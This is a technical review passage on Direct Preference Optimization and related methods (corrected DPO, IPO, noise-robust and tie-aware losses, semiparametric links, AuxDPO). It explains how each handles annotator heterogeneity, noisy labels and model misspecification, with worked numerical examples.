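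### Linking labels to people

Knowing which labels came from the same person gives some information about how strongly people differ. Single labels split evenly between A and B if everyone is indifferent, but also if half the population always chooses A and the other half always chooses B. Asking people twice distinguishes the two cases, because indifferent people give the same answer only half the time, while people with fixed preferences give the same answer every time.

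Shirali and colleagues use this in a corrected form of DPO. A Taylor expansion of the logistic function around the average gap m gives

preference probability ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × (variance of the gap across people).

Standard DPO keeps only the first term. The variance can be estimated by training a second model on pairs of comparisons labelled by the same person. This model predicts how likely one person is to make two given choices. Nobody has to label the same pair twice, because the model can generalise across comparisons.

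The true preference for medium over long summaries is 50.3%. With the true average gap of −0.33, the first term alone gives 41.7%, and adding the correction with the true variance of 3.6 gives 48.9%. But the variance estimate is also approximate. In this example it would be 1.8, which would give a corrected figure of 45.3%. This may help explain why Shirali and colleagues got better results by making the correction stronger than the theory suggests. In a small simulation with three types, their corrected DPO moved towards the responses with the highest average reward, while standard DPO favoured a compromise.

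The right policy can be recovered exactly if one person of each type labels every pair. With k equally common types, the odds of all k people choosing A rather than all choosing B are the product of their individual odds. The logarithm of that product is k times the average reward gap, so DPO recovers the right policy when it is applied only to the unanimous cases and the implicit reward gap is multiplied by k.

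Discarding disagreements wastes most of the data. Three readers, one of each type, would agree on medium against long only 9.4% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this general form that recovers the right policy must discard every case of disagreement. They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on pairs labelled by three simulated types with different preferences about length. Agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test did not measure the effect of discarding data. As a less wasteful alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabelling the pairs and then running DPO.

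### Learning the types

When nobody knows the types, an algorithm can try to infer them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine DPO with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting mixtures. It trains several policies, one per type, by repeating two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, from how well that type's policy predicts the annotator's labels.
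2. Retrain each policy with a DPO loss in which an annotator's labels count in proportion to that probability.

For example, if two types are equally common, and the first type's policy gives each of an annotator's three labels a probability of 0.8 while the second's gives each 0.4, the annotator belongs to the first type with probability 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.4³), or 89%.

One pairwise comparison per person isn't enough to identify the distribution of preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues give the example of two equal-sized groups with opposite rewards, who together split 50–50 on every pair, just as indifferent people would. Asking people to pick the best of three responses distinguishes these groups from indifferent people. If one group gives three responses rewards of 4, 0 and −4 and the other reverses them, people pick the middle response about 2% of the time, whereas indifferent people would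 pick it a third of the time. If the reward is linear and the data meet some conditions, such choices identify the whole distribution of preferences. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for two pairwise comparisons per person.

In practice the gains have been modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities, two of them opposites, and each person made one choice. The method's accuracy on the two opposites was 58% when people chose among three options, and 52% and 55% when they chose between two. Ordinary DPO scored 53% and 51%. Accuracy reached 76% and 77% when training used known types and plenty of data. In a second test, on simulated users from four countries, the method averaged 73.5% accuracy when each country got the policy that suited it best, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DPO. The method also assumes a limited number of distinct types, and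 its result depends on the starting guess. When Aouad and colleagues tried a similar algorithm for reward models, using two types improved on the standard fit, but using three or five did worse than using two. The sign estimator did better than all of these.

If the groups are known, training can concentrate on the group whose preferences the policy predicts worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest DPO loss of any group. A group's weight grows as its losses accumulate, so later updates favour groups that the policy predicts poorly. They tested a squared-loss version on Gemma-2B with survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-performing country, and it narrowed the differences between countries.

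The method proposed by Ramesh and colleagues adds the group's name to the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. It therefore does more to divide limited training capacity between groups than to settle conflicts over a single answer. A group's loss can also be high because its members disagree with each other, and giving that group extra weight can't fix this. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can lower average performance and helps little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

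### Is average reward the right aim?

Shirali and colleagues argue for ranking responses by average reward. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes none of that type's choices, so they say it shouldn't change the ranking of responses either. They prove that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only rules that meet this requirement among those that combine the types' rewards for each response separately. Equal weights per person are then the natural choice. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type doesn't meet the requirement, because adding 10 to one type's rewards can change which type is worst off.

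Borda count falls outside this theorem because it also uses the rewards of other responses. Chidambaram and colleagues merge their policies into one by minimising the largest regret of any type, and this criterion also falls outside the theorem. Regret is the reward a type loses compared with its own best policy, so adding a constant to all of that type's rewards does not change it.

The summary-length example shows how much depends on the aim. Leaving out the KL penalty, the choices are as follows.

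| Aim | Summaries chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Highest average reward | Short or long, in any mixture |
| Highest Borda count | Medium |
| Majority winner | Medium |
| Highest reward for the worst-off type | Medium |
| Smallest maximum regret | Short and long, half the time each |

Medium is a reasonable choice if the aim is a summary that every reader finds tolerable. Halpern and colleagues likewise describe Borda count as favouring widely accepted responses over polarising ones, and note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Majority rule avoids Borda's dependence on how often each alternative appears, but it ignores the strength of preferences and has no winner when there is a Condorcet cycle.

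Maximising average reward protects minorities with a lot at stake, such as the students who need Pell Grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the same property could be dangerous, because it also caters to people with the most extreme preferences. Measuring the stakes is also a problem, because the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from how consistently someone chooses. A decisive annotator therefore appears to care more than a hesitant one, even if both would benefit equally. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of aim is a social and political question, and that policymakers might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged people.

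## What happens when labels are certain, noisy or tied?

If everyone prefers response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward gap, because the logistic function approaches 1 without reaching it. In the closed-form solution, the policy's odds of A over B equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), so B's probability falls to zero whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty and has no effect when they are certain.

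Small samples can produce the same result even when people's preferences are not certain. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, which means a reward gap of 1.39, and three of them label the pair. The probability that all three choose A is 0.8³, or 51%, and if they do, the gap that best fits their labels is infinite. Every pair looks certain in a dataset with only one label per pair.

Training stops before any reward gap becomes infinite, but when β is small, even a moderate gap requires an extreme change in the policy's odds. For DPO to predict a preference of 98% at β = 0.1, the policy's odds of producing the preferred response rather than the other must be about e^40, or 2 × 10^17, times the reference model's.

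RLHF starts from the same labels, and its best-fitting rewards are also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the KL penalty work normally in the second stage. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, but stopping its training early is a partial remedy because the benefit comes from the regularisation, not from having a separate model. A DPO policy whose implicit reward gap stopped at 4 would have the same odds between A and B as an RLHF policy trained on a reward gap of 4.

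### ΨPO and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prefer to change the objective. Let μ be the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison, and let Ψ be any function that never decreases. Their general objective, ΨPO, is to maximise

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to z)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy and z from μ. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to z)) over z. The objective then has the same form as in RLHF, with g in place of the reward, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β).

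If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward of the alternatives. That average is the same for every y, so the best policy is the same as in DPO and RLHF. Log-odds rise steeply as a preference probability nears certainty. An increase from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, slightly more than an increase from 50% to 90%.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q, which makes g(y) the Borda count. A Borda count lies between 0 and 1, so IPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by at most exp(1/β), even when one of them always wins.

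Estimating g would take a separate model, so the paper derives a loss that needs only labelled pairs. Define the log-ratio gap

h(A,B) = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

At the best policy, h(A,B) = (g(A) − g(B))/β for every pair. If g were known, training could minimise the average squared difference between the two sides. The label can stand in for g. Let I be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, and minimise the average of

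(h(A,B) − I/β)².

This average differs from the one with the true g only by a constant. The substitution works over the whole distribution but not for each pair, because I doesn't average to g(A) − g(B) on a given pair. It works overall because A and B are drawn independently from μ, and h is a term for A minus the same term for B. Averaging over opponents turns I into g(A) in A's term and 1 − g(B) in B's term. Together, the two terms give the same result as the true g.

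Each labelled pair enters the loss in both orders. With y_w first, I = 1 and the pair contributes (h − 1/β)², where h is short for h(y_w,y_l). With y_l first, I = 0 and it contributes h². Half the sum is, up to a constant,

(h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2β))².

IPO raises a pair's log-ratio gap if it is below 1/(2β) and lowers it if it is above. The implicit reward gap is β times the log-ratio gap, so its target is ½ for every pair.

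When a pair has many labels and a share p of them favour A, the two losses on that pair alone are lowest at these implicit reward gaps:

| Share preferring A | DPO: log(p/(1−p)) | IPO: p − ½ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

In the example with three labels, IPO's gap is 0.5 if all three favour A and 0.17 if two do. Over many such samples, the gap averages 0.3, the correct value for an 80% preference.

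Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that the IPO loss has one global minimum and no other local minima if μ, the reference policy and the policies being considered all give positive probability to the same responses. The proof writes the loss in terms of logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities. The loss is quadratic in the differences between logits, so it is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged. The theorem assumes a separate logit for each response, so it doesn't guarantee a single minimum in the weights of a neural network.

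The paper's experiments use three or four possible responses and no prompt. In one, the data consisted of one win each for A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose A at every β tested. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. Its exact optimum for these data gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1. When a response never won, DPO also drove its probability to zero at every β. Cases like this are common in real data, because most responses appear once or not at all.

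In another test, at β = 0.1, IPO favoured a response that beat each of its three rivals 75% of the time, while DPO favoured one that beat a single rival 99% of the time and lost to the other two. The DPO result is puzzling because, if every pair appears equally often, the response that IPO favoured has the most wins, so the DPO optimum should favour it too. Uneven sampling or unfinished training might explain the result.

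### How IPO depends on the sampled responses

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the DPO optimum doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data, but the IPO optimum does. In the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the reference policy is uniform. At β = 0.1, the DPO optimum makes A 22,000 times as likely as B. The IPO optimum makes A 4.8 times as likely as B if C makes up 90% of the sampled responses, and 9.3 times as likely if C makes up 10%. The ratio is lower when C is common because A and B both usually beat C, so comparisons with C do little to separate them.

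*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that sampling can also change the order of the responses. For any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences for which one response beats every other by majority vote but IPO does not rank it first. IPO would rank it first under another sampling distribution, but choosing one requires some knowledge of the preferences. For some preferences with a consistent order, changing the sampling distribution can move the best response to any rank except the last.

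These reversals can't happen when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the model implies strong stochastic transitivity, which rules them out. The size of the gaps still depends on sampling. Under a further condition on the preferences, sampling the top-ranked responses more often widens the gaps between them and makes the policy less varied. This matters most when each round's policy supplies the responses for the next round. The paper proves that IPO can then oscillate or collapse onto a few responses.

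### Labels that are sometimes wrong

DPO reacts strongly to wrong labels. Its gradient weight is largest on pairs where the policy's ranking contradicts the label, and once a policy has learned the right order from other pairs, its ranking contradicts every wrong label. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace et al., 2024) attributes DPO's overfitting partly to this, and adds that a policy which has already overfitted can also receive large updates from pairs that are nearly tied.

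In the usual model of noise, every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. If the true probability of preferring A is p, the recorded labels favour A with probability (1−ε)p + ε(1−p). With 10% of labels flipped, an 80% preference therefore looks like a 74% preference.

Write ℓ for the DPO loss with the recorded label and ℓ′ for the loss with that label reversed. A method known as conservative DPO replaces ℓ with the label-smoothed loss

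(1−ε)ℓ + εℓ′.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the smoothed loss from the noise model. If d is the implicit reward gap and ε is the probability that a label is flipped, the recorded label has probability (1−ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the exact loss for noisy labels.

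On a pair with one label, the smoothed loss is lowest where σ(d) = 1 − ε, so the target log-odds are log((1−ε)/ε). Smoothing therefore also removes the need for an infinite gap when the label is certain. At 10% flips the target is 2.2, more than four times IPO's.

Smoothing doesn't undo the noise, however. It pulls predictions towards 50%, and the flips have already done that. To remove the bias, Chowdhury and colleagues look for a loss whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. The solution is

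[(1−ε)ℓ − εℓ′] / (1−2ε),

which is 1.125ℓ − 0.125ℓ′ at 10% flips. If the flip had not happened, the loss would be 1.125 times the clean loss minus 0.125 times the reversed one. If it had, the two would trade places. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, the reversed terms cancel and exactly one clean loss remains.

DPO's gradient weight on a pair with gap d is σ(−d). Smoothing subtracts ε from this weight, so it reaches zero at a finite gap and then turns negative. The unbiased correction instead adds ε/(1−2ε), so the weight never falls below 0.125 when 10% of labels are flipped. On a pair with a single label, the unbiased loss therefore decreases without limit as the gap grows, which makes the problem of certain labels worse. The unbiased correction works only when the policy generalises across enough similar pairs for the flips to average out.

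It also needs more data. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and with a known flip rate ε, the paper proves an error bound proportional to 1/(1−2ε). Matching the accuracy reached with clean labels then takes about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many pairs, or 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

The main experiment repeated the film review task from the original DPO paper, again with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The researchers kept 10,000 training pairs with a clear difference in reward and reversed each label with probability 0.4.

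| Training | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| Unbiased loss | 0.99 |
| SLiC (a method with a hinge loss) | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Smoothed loss | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The unbiased loss did as well as training on clean labels, but the task favours it. The classifier always ranks the same text in a pair higher, so the true preference is 100% and a larger gap is always better. This measure also ignores distance from the reference policy. When 40% of labels are flipped, the recorded preference is 60%. The best implicit reward gap for one pair is then infinite under the unbiased loss, 0.41 under DPO, 0.10 under IPO and 0.08 under the smoothed loss with the correct ε. Ranking the losses by reward gives nearly the same order.

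Smoothing did help when the researchers applied it to a separate reward model and then ran reinforcement learning. The mean reward was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. In a dialogue test with Llama-2-7B and ε set to 0.1, DPO improved the win rate by 46% relative to the starting model, smoothing by 39% and the unbiased loss by 51%.

### When the flip rate is wrong or uneven

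Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the flip rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Suppose the true preference is 80%, with log-odds of 1.39, and the real flip rate is 10%. The fitted log-odds depend on the assumed flip rate as follows.

| Assumed flip rate | Smoothed loss | Unbiased loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (DPO) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 1.19 |
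| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 26% | 0.47 | infinite |

Overestimating the flip rate makes the smoothed loss too conservative and can make the unbiased loss diverge. The labels on this pair alone don't determine the flip rate, because an 80% preference with 10% flips produces the same distribution of labels as a 74% preference with none.

A flip rate that is correct on average can be wrong for most pairs. Suppose half the pairs have no flipped labels, the other half have 20% of their labels flipped, and the true preference is 80% for every pair. The unbiased loss with ε = 0.1 then gives log-odds of 1.95 on the reliable pairs and 0.97 on the unreliable ones. People probably make more mistakes on long or technical answers, so uneven rates are more realistic than a single rate.

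*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore makes the flip probability depend on the pair. According to Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, this method estimates the probability by logistic regression on features of the pair, and its estimates are reliable only if that regression is correct. They instead give each pair its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and set the probability of the recorded label to

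w × P(recorded winner preferred) + (1−w) × P(recorded loser preferred).

A weight w of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ ignores the pair, and 0 reverses the label. Training starts from a DPO fit, then alternates between updating the weights and the policy. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 on pairs where the policy agrees with the label or disagrees only mildly. Stronger disagreement lowers w, which can reach 0 because the penalty levels off.

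A single label gives little evidence of whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true reward gap d, and assumed a 50% chance of a flip, would misjudge whether a label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 2% for a gap of 4. Finding every flip among n pairs requires gaps of about log n, or 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. Correcting individual labels can therefore work only on pairs with a large reward gap.

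In their language model tests with 10–30% of labels flipped, DPO got steadily worse as flips increased. Their method's win rate didn't fall, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on the clean labels. Undoing the added flips can't explain why it beat DPO on clean labels, so the method must also be doing something else, such as correcting errors in the original labels or preventing overfitting. The method also risks reversing labels that aren't mistakes, because the noise model doesn't distinguish an annotator's error from a strong minority preference. Both contradict the policy, so the method would reverse both.

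To identify doubtful pairs, Houliston and colleagues train several reward models and use their disagreement as an uncertainty u for each response. One version of their method subtracts u from the reward, which adds u(y_w) − u(y_l) to the implicit reward gap in the DPO loss. This has no effect when both responses are equally uncertain. Their preferred version multiplies the reward by exp(−u/T), where the constant T controls the strength of the penalty. Each implicit reward in the loss is then multiplied by exp(u/T). If that factor is 2 for both responses, the policy needs only half the usual log-ratio gap to reach the same predicted preference. This version improved on DPO with GPT-2 Medium on the Anthropic dialogue data. It scales down the change in the policy, but a label treated as certain still has no finite target.

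### Ties

Developers usually discard pairs in which the two responses are similar in quality, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the same practice in Llama 3 and Qwen2. The paper adapts two older statistical models that assign ties their own probability, so that training can keep these pairs.

In the model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a judge notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold α. With d for the reward of A minus the reward of B,

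P(A wins) = σ(d − α),
P(B wins) = σ(−d − α),
P(tie) = (exp(2α) − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α).

Davidson's model from 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

P(A wins) = exp(d/2) / [exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν],
P(tie) = 2ν / [exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν].

Here ν controls how common ties are. Ties are impossible at α = 0 in Rao and Kupper's model and at ν = 0 in Davidson's, and both models then reduce to Bradley–Terry. Davidson's model keeps the odds of A winning against B winning at exp(d), as Luce's axiom requires. At d = 1, that is 2.7 to 1, whereas Rao and Kupper's model with α = log 3 gives 4.4 to 1, which violates the axiom.

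*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces tie-rank oriented direct preference optimisation (TODO). Its ternary model, with win, loss and tie as outcomes, uses the same formulas as Rao and Kupper's but sets α = 0.5, which makes ties much rarer.

| Reward gap | Ties, Rao–Kupper (α = log 3) | Ties, Davidson (ν = 1) | Ties, TODO (α = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% | 20% |
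| 2 | 25% | 39% | 11% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% | 2% |

All three methods substitute the implicit reward gap for d and minimise the negative log probability of the recorded outcome. Training on a tie moves the gap towards zero from either side, whereas DPO would always push the gap in favour of whichever response happened to be labelled the winner. Training on a win still pushes the gap up without limit, so modelling ties doesn't solve the problem of labels that are certain.

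Chen and colleagues tested their versions on translation with a 7-billion-parameter model, BLOOMZ-mt-7b. For each sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair. They also tested summarisation with Pythia-2.8B, where they treated pairs as ties if a first round of DPO could barely separate them.

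Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response labelled as the winner, lowered performance and kept the policy closer to the reference. When either tie model was trained with the tied pairs included, it performed similarly to DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but with a smaller KL divergence from the reference.

The policies trained on ties were also much less overconfident. DPO trained only on clear pairs predicted preference probabilities close to 0% or 100%, even for held-out ties. The researchers also used the implicit rewards, with β = 0.1, to classify held-out pairs as clear or tied. Under the Rao–Kupper rule, DPO trained on clear pairs classified 60% correctly, DPO trained on both kinds 67%, and the Rao–Kupper version 73%. Davidson's version reached 74% under its own rule. Half of these test pairs were ties by design, a far larger share than most datasets are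 likely to contain.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. They counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same quality score. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, TODO scored highest with Llama 3 at 20% ties, reaching 6.91 against 6.73 for DPO on the same data. With Mistral, TODO did best without ties, scoring 6.74 against DPO's 6.46, and TODO's score fell as ties increased.

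The Mistral result can't come from learning about ties. On decisive pairs, TODO differs from DPO only in the margin α, which changes the gradient weight from σ(−d) to σ(α − d). The results also vary a good deal between runs. DPO's average on six other benchmarks with Mistral was 66.2 without ties, 70.6 with 10% and 65.6 with 30%, which is too erratic to be an effect of ties alone.

Results on human votes from Chatbot Arena are more encouraging. When 17% of the training data were ties, TODO correctly predicted 78.5% of held-out preferences and DPO 76.3%. Without ties, DPO was slightly ahead, at 77.5% against 76.8%. Ties in human votes therefore seem to carry some useful information, though TODO's best result is only one percentage point above DPO's.

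### Other link functions

The logistic curve may be wrong even if every response has one score. IPO in effect replaces it with a straight line. If the probability of preferring A to B were ½ plus the difference between their rewards, their Borda counts would differ by the same amount, and IPO would recover the rewards exactly. With any other curve, the reward differences IPO learns depend on which responses people compare.

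In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) estimates the link from the data instead of choosing one. If the family of policies contains the best policy for the true reward, the preference probability is an unknown increasing function of the log-ratio gap h(A,B) alone, which economists call a single-index model. Changing β only stretches that function horizontally, so the data don't determine β. Developers instead set how strongly the policy changes afterwards, to meet a limit on KL divergence.

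The data can reveal both the gaps and the link because gaps are additive. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the two gaps are equal under any strictly increasing link that treats both responses alike. The gap between A and C is then twice as large, so the share preferring A to C gives another point on the curve. A share of 88% fits the logistic function, while 80% would point to a different link. Identifying the whole curve takes at least three responses per prompt and a wide range of gaps. Datasets with one pair per prompt lack a third response, so the link has to be inferred by generalising across prompts.

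Kallus proposes several ways to train the policy. Profiled SPO alternates between fitting the best non-decreasing curve to the current gaps and improving the policy under that curve. Orthogonalised SPO estimates the curve by smoothing, predicting the preference for a pair as a weighted average of the labels on pairs with similar gaps. Its loss stays the same if the sign of every gap is flipped, so the method checks the sign against the labels at the end.

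Ranking SPO compares pairs of responses with other pairs instead of estimating a curve. It favours policies that give larger gaps to pairs whose first response won than to pairs whose first response lost. The practical version minimises log(1 + exp(−s_i − s_j)), where s_i and s_j are the log-ratio gaps between the preferred and rejected responses in two different pairs. This loss brings back a logistic function, so the proof for the exact ranking method doesn't carry over directly.

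A simulation with 10 possible responses and 1,000 preference pairs tested the methods under the link

½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)),

where u is the reward gap. At s = 0 this is a logistic curve. At s = 1.5 it is nearly flat in the middle, so a gap of 1 gives a preference of 56% and a gap of 2 gives 94%. All methods did well at s = 0. DPO got worse as s increased, and so did ranking SPO, though it coped with small departures. Profiled SPO stayed roughly level but was weaker overall, while orthogonalised SPO was the best throughout.

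Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B on 5,000 prompts. A Skywork reward model supplied the true rewards, and the same family of links generated the labels. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the logistic curve. This time ranking SPO was the most stable alternative, and the two methods that estimate a curve were noisy. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because there were only four runs.

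These experiments show that a wrong link can harm DPO, but the distortion was artificial and may be larger than any in human preferences. A learned link also can't represent violations of strong transitivity, such as those Chawla and colleagues found in language models' choices.

Kallus also considers links that differ between pairs, as they would if some comparisons were harder to judge than others. If we assume only that each link gives a 50% preference when two responses have equal reward, we can learn from the labels which response is better but generally not by how much. The best policy under a KL penalty depends on both.

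## What happens when the language model cannot represent the reward behind the data?

Even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and labels are unlimited, DPO can fail when the policy cannot express the true reward. The same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses, so changing one response's probability changes others, and the implicit rewards can't vary freely. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then selects the expressible implicit rewards whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. As in the earlier projection result, each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the mix of pairs determines which errors DPO makes.

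### A policy with one parameter

In the paper's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy's probabilities for them are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. A's implicit reward exceeds C's by βθ, and C's exceeds B's by the same amount. C's implicit reward is therefore halfway between A's and B's for every θ, although C has the lowest true reward.

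Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and β = 10. The true reward gap between them is 1, so DPO sets βθ to about 1, which makes θ about 0.1. This policy can raise A relative to C only by lowering B relative to C.

| Policy | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
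| RLHF with the same one-parameter policy | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.02 |
| Best unrestricted policy | 33.2% | 36.7% | 30.1% | 2.07 |

DPO lowers the probability of the best response and leaves the policy worse than it was before training, even though every preference probability in the data is correct.

The changes are small because β = 10 keeps the policy close to the reference. Gopalan and colleagues' general proofs assume a large β, but the reward gaps in this example are exact for any β. At β = 0.1, DPO would set θ to 10 and produce A almost every time, for an average reward of 2, whereas RLHF would produce B almost every time, for an average reward of 3.

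The failure also depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO sets θ to about −0.043 at β = 10, close to RLHF's −0.05. DPO moves θ in the wrong direction only when comparisons of A with C are more than about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of each of the other two pairs.

Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem here because a separate reward model can learn the rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy has an average reward of 2.00 and incurs no KL penalty, so the policy RLHF chooses can't have an average reward below 2.00. The same argument works for any policy class, provided the reward model is accurate. If the reward model also had to put C's reward halfway between A's and B's, RLHF would lead to the same policy as DPO.

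### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response an extra number δ that is added to its implicit reward during training and discarded afterwards. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) + δ(x,y_w) − δ(x,y_l) ).

If δ could take any values, it could explain all the preferences by itself and the policy would have no reason to change. AuxDPO therefore allows only values for which

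average over prompts and reference responses of δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) = 0.

A δ that meets this condition belongs to the null space of a matrix built from the policy's gradients. Adding δ to the reward doesn't change the average reward the policy could gain from any small step away from the reference. RLHF with a large β takes only a small step, so it reaches nearly the same policy with or without δ.

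In the example, a small change in θ moves probability between A and B and leaves C almost unchanged. Only the difference between the rewards of A and B matters, so the condition requires δ to be equal for A and B. AuxDPO can then fit the three true gaps exactly, with δ 1.5 higher for A and B than for C, and βθ = −0.5. This gives θ = −0.05, as in RLHF. However, AuxDPO can't make up for missing comparisons. If people compared only A with C, any θ would fit with a suitable δ.

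AuxDPO stores one δ for each of the 2n responses in a dataset of n pairs. When there are more trainable parameters than responses, the gradients may be linearly independent, and then only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty calculated on each batch and keep δ from shrinking to zero. The proof therefore only loosely supports the method used in their full fine-tuning experiments.

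Three models were trained on UltraFeedback and tested on whether they gave the better response in each RewardBench 2 pair a higher probability than the worse one. The figures are percentage changes from the untrained model's accuracy.

| Model | DPO | AuxDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −8.2 | +18.4 |

AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was smaller when training and test data came from the same benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B trained and tested on RewardBench 2, the gains were 56.0% for DPO and 66.7% for AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues also checked this model's generated answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Training on UltraFeedback raised accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO made the model worse in five of the ten subjects they list, including law and history.

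These are large improvements, but their cause is uncertain. In tests with 20 random seeds, AuxDPO's advantage was clear when only the last layer or a small adapter could change, as the theory predicts. But the gains in the table come from training all the parameters, which should leave the least misspecification. AuxDPO may also reduce overfitting, because a separate δ for each response can absorb part of a label that the policy would otherwise have to fit. None of the language model experiments includes two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it was designed to reach.

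### When the reward model is also limited

RLHF loses its advantage if the reward model is weaker than the language model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* analyses the possible combinations, assuming Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It measures each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. It also covers online DPO, in which the current policy generates new pairs for labelling throughout training.

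| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express the best policy? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find it |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO and online DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and both can express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
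| No | No, and one can express more than the other | Either can win |

Online DPO can outperform RLHF in the fourth case because it fits the reward best on the responses that the current policy produces. RLHF fixes its reward model before the policy starts to change, so the model may be accurate on responses that the policy no longer gives.

The paper tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, with another model supplying the true reward. Freezing half of the policy's layers favoured RLHF, and weakening the reward model favoured online DPO. The paper argues that weak policies are the more common problem, though developers sometimes use a much smaller network for the reward. OpenAI, for example, trained a 175-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

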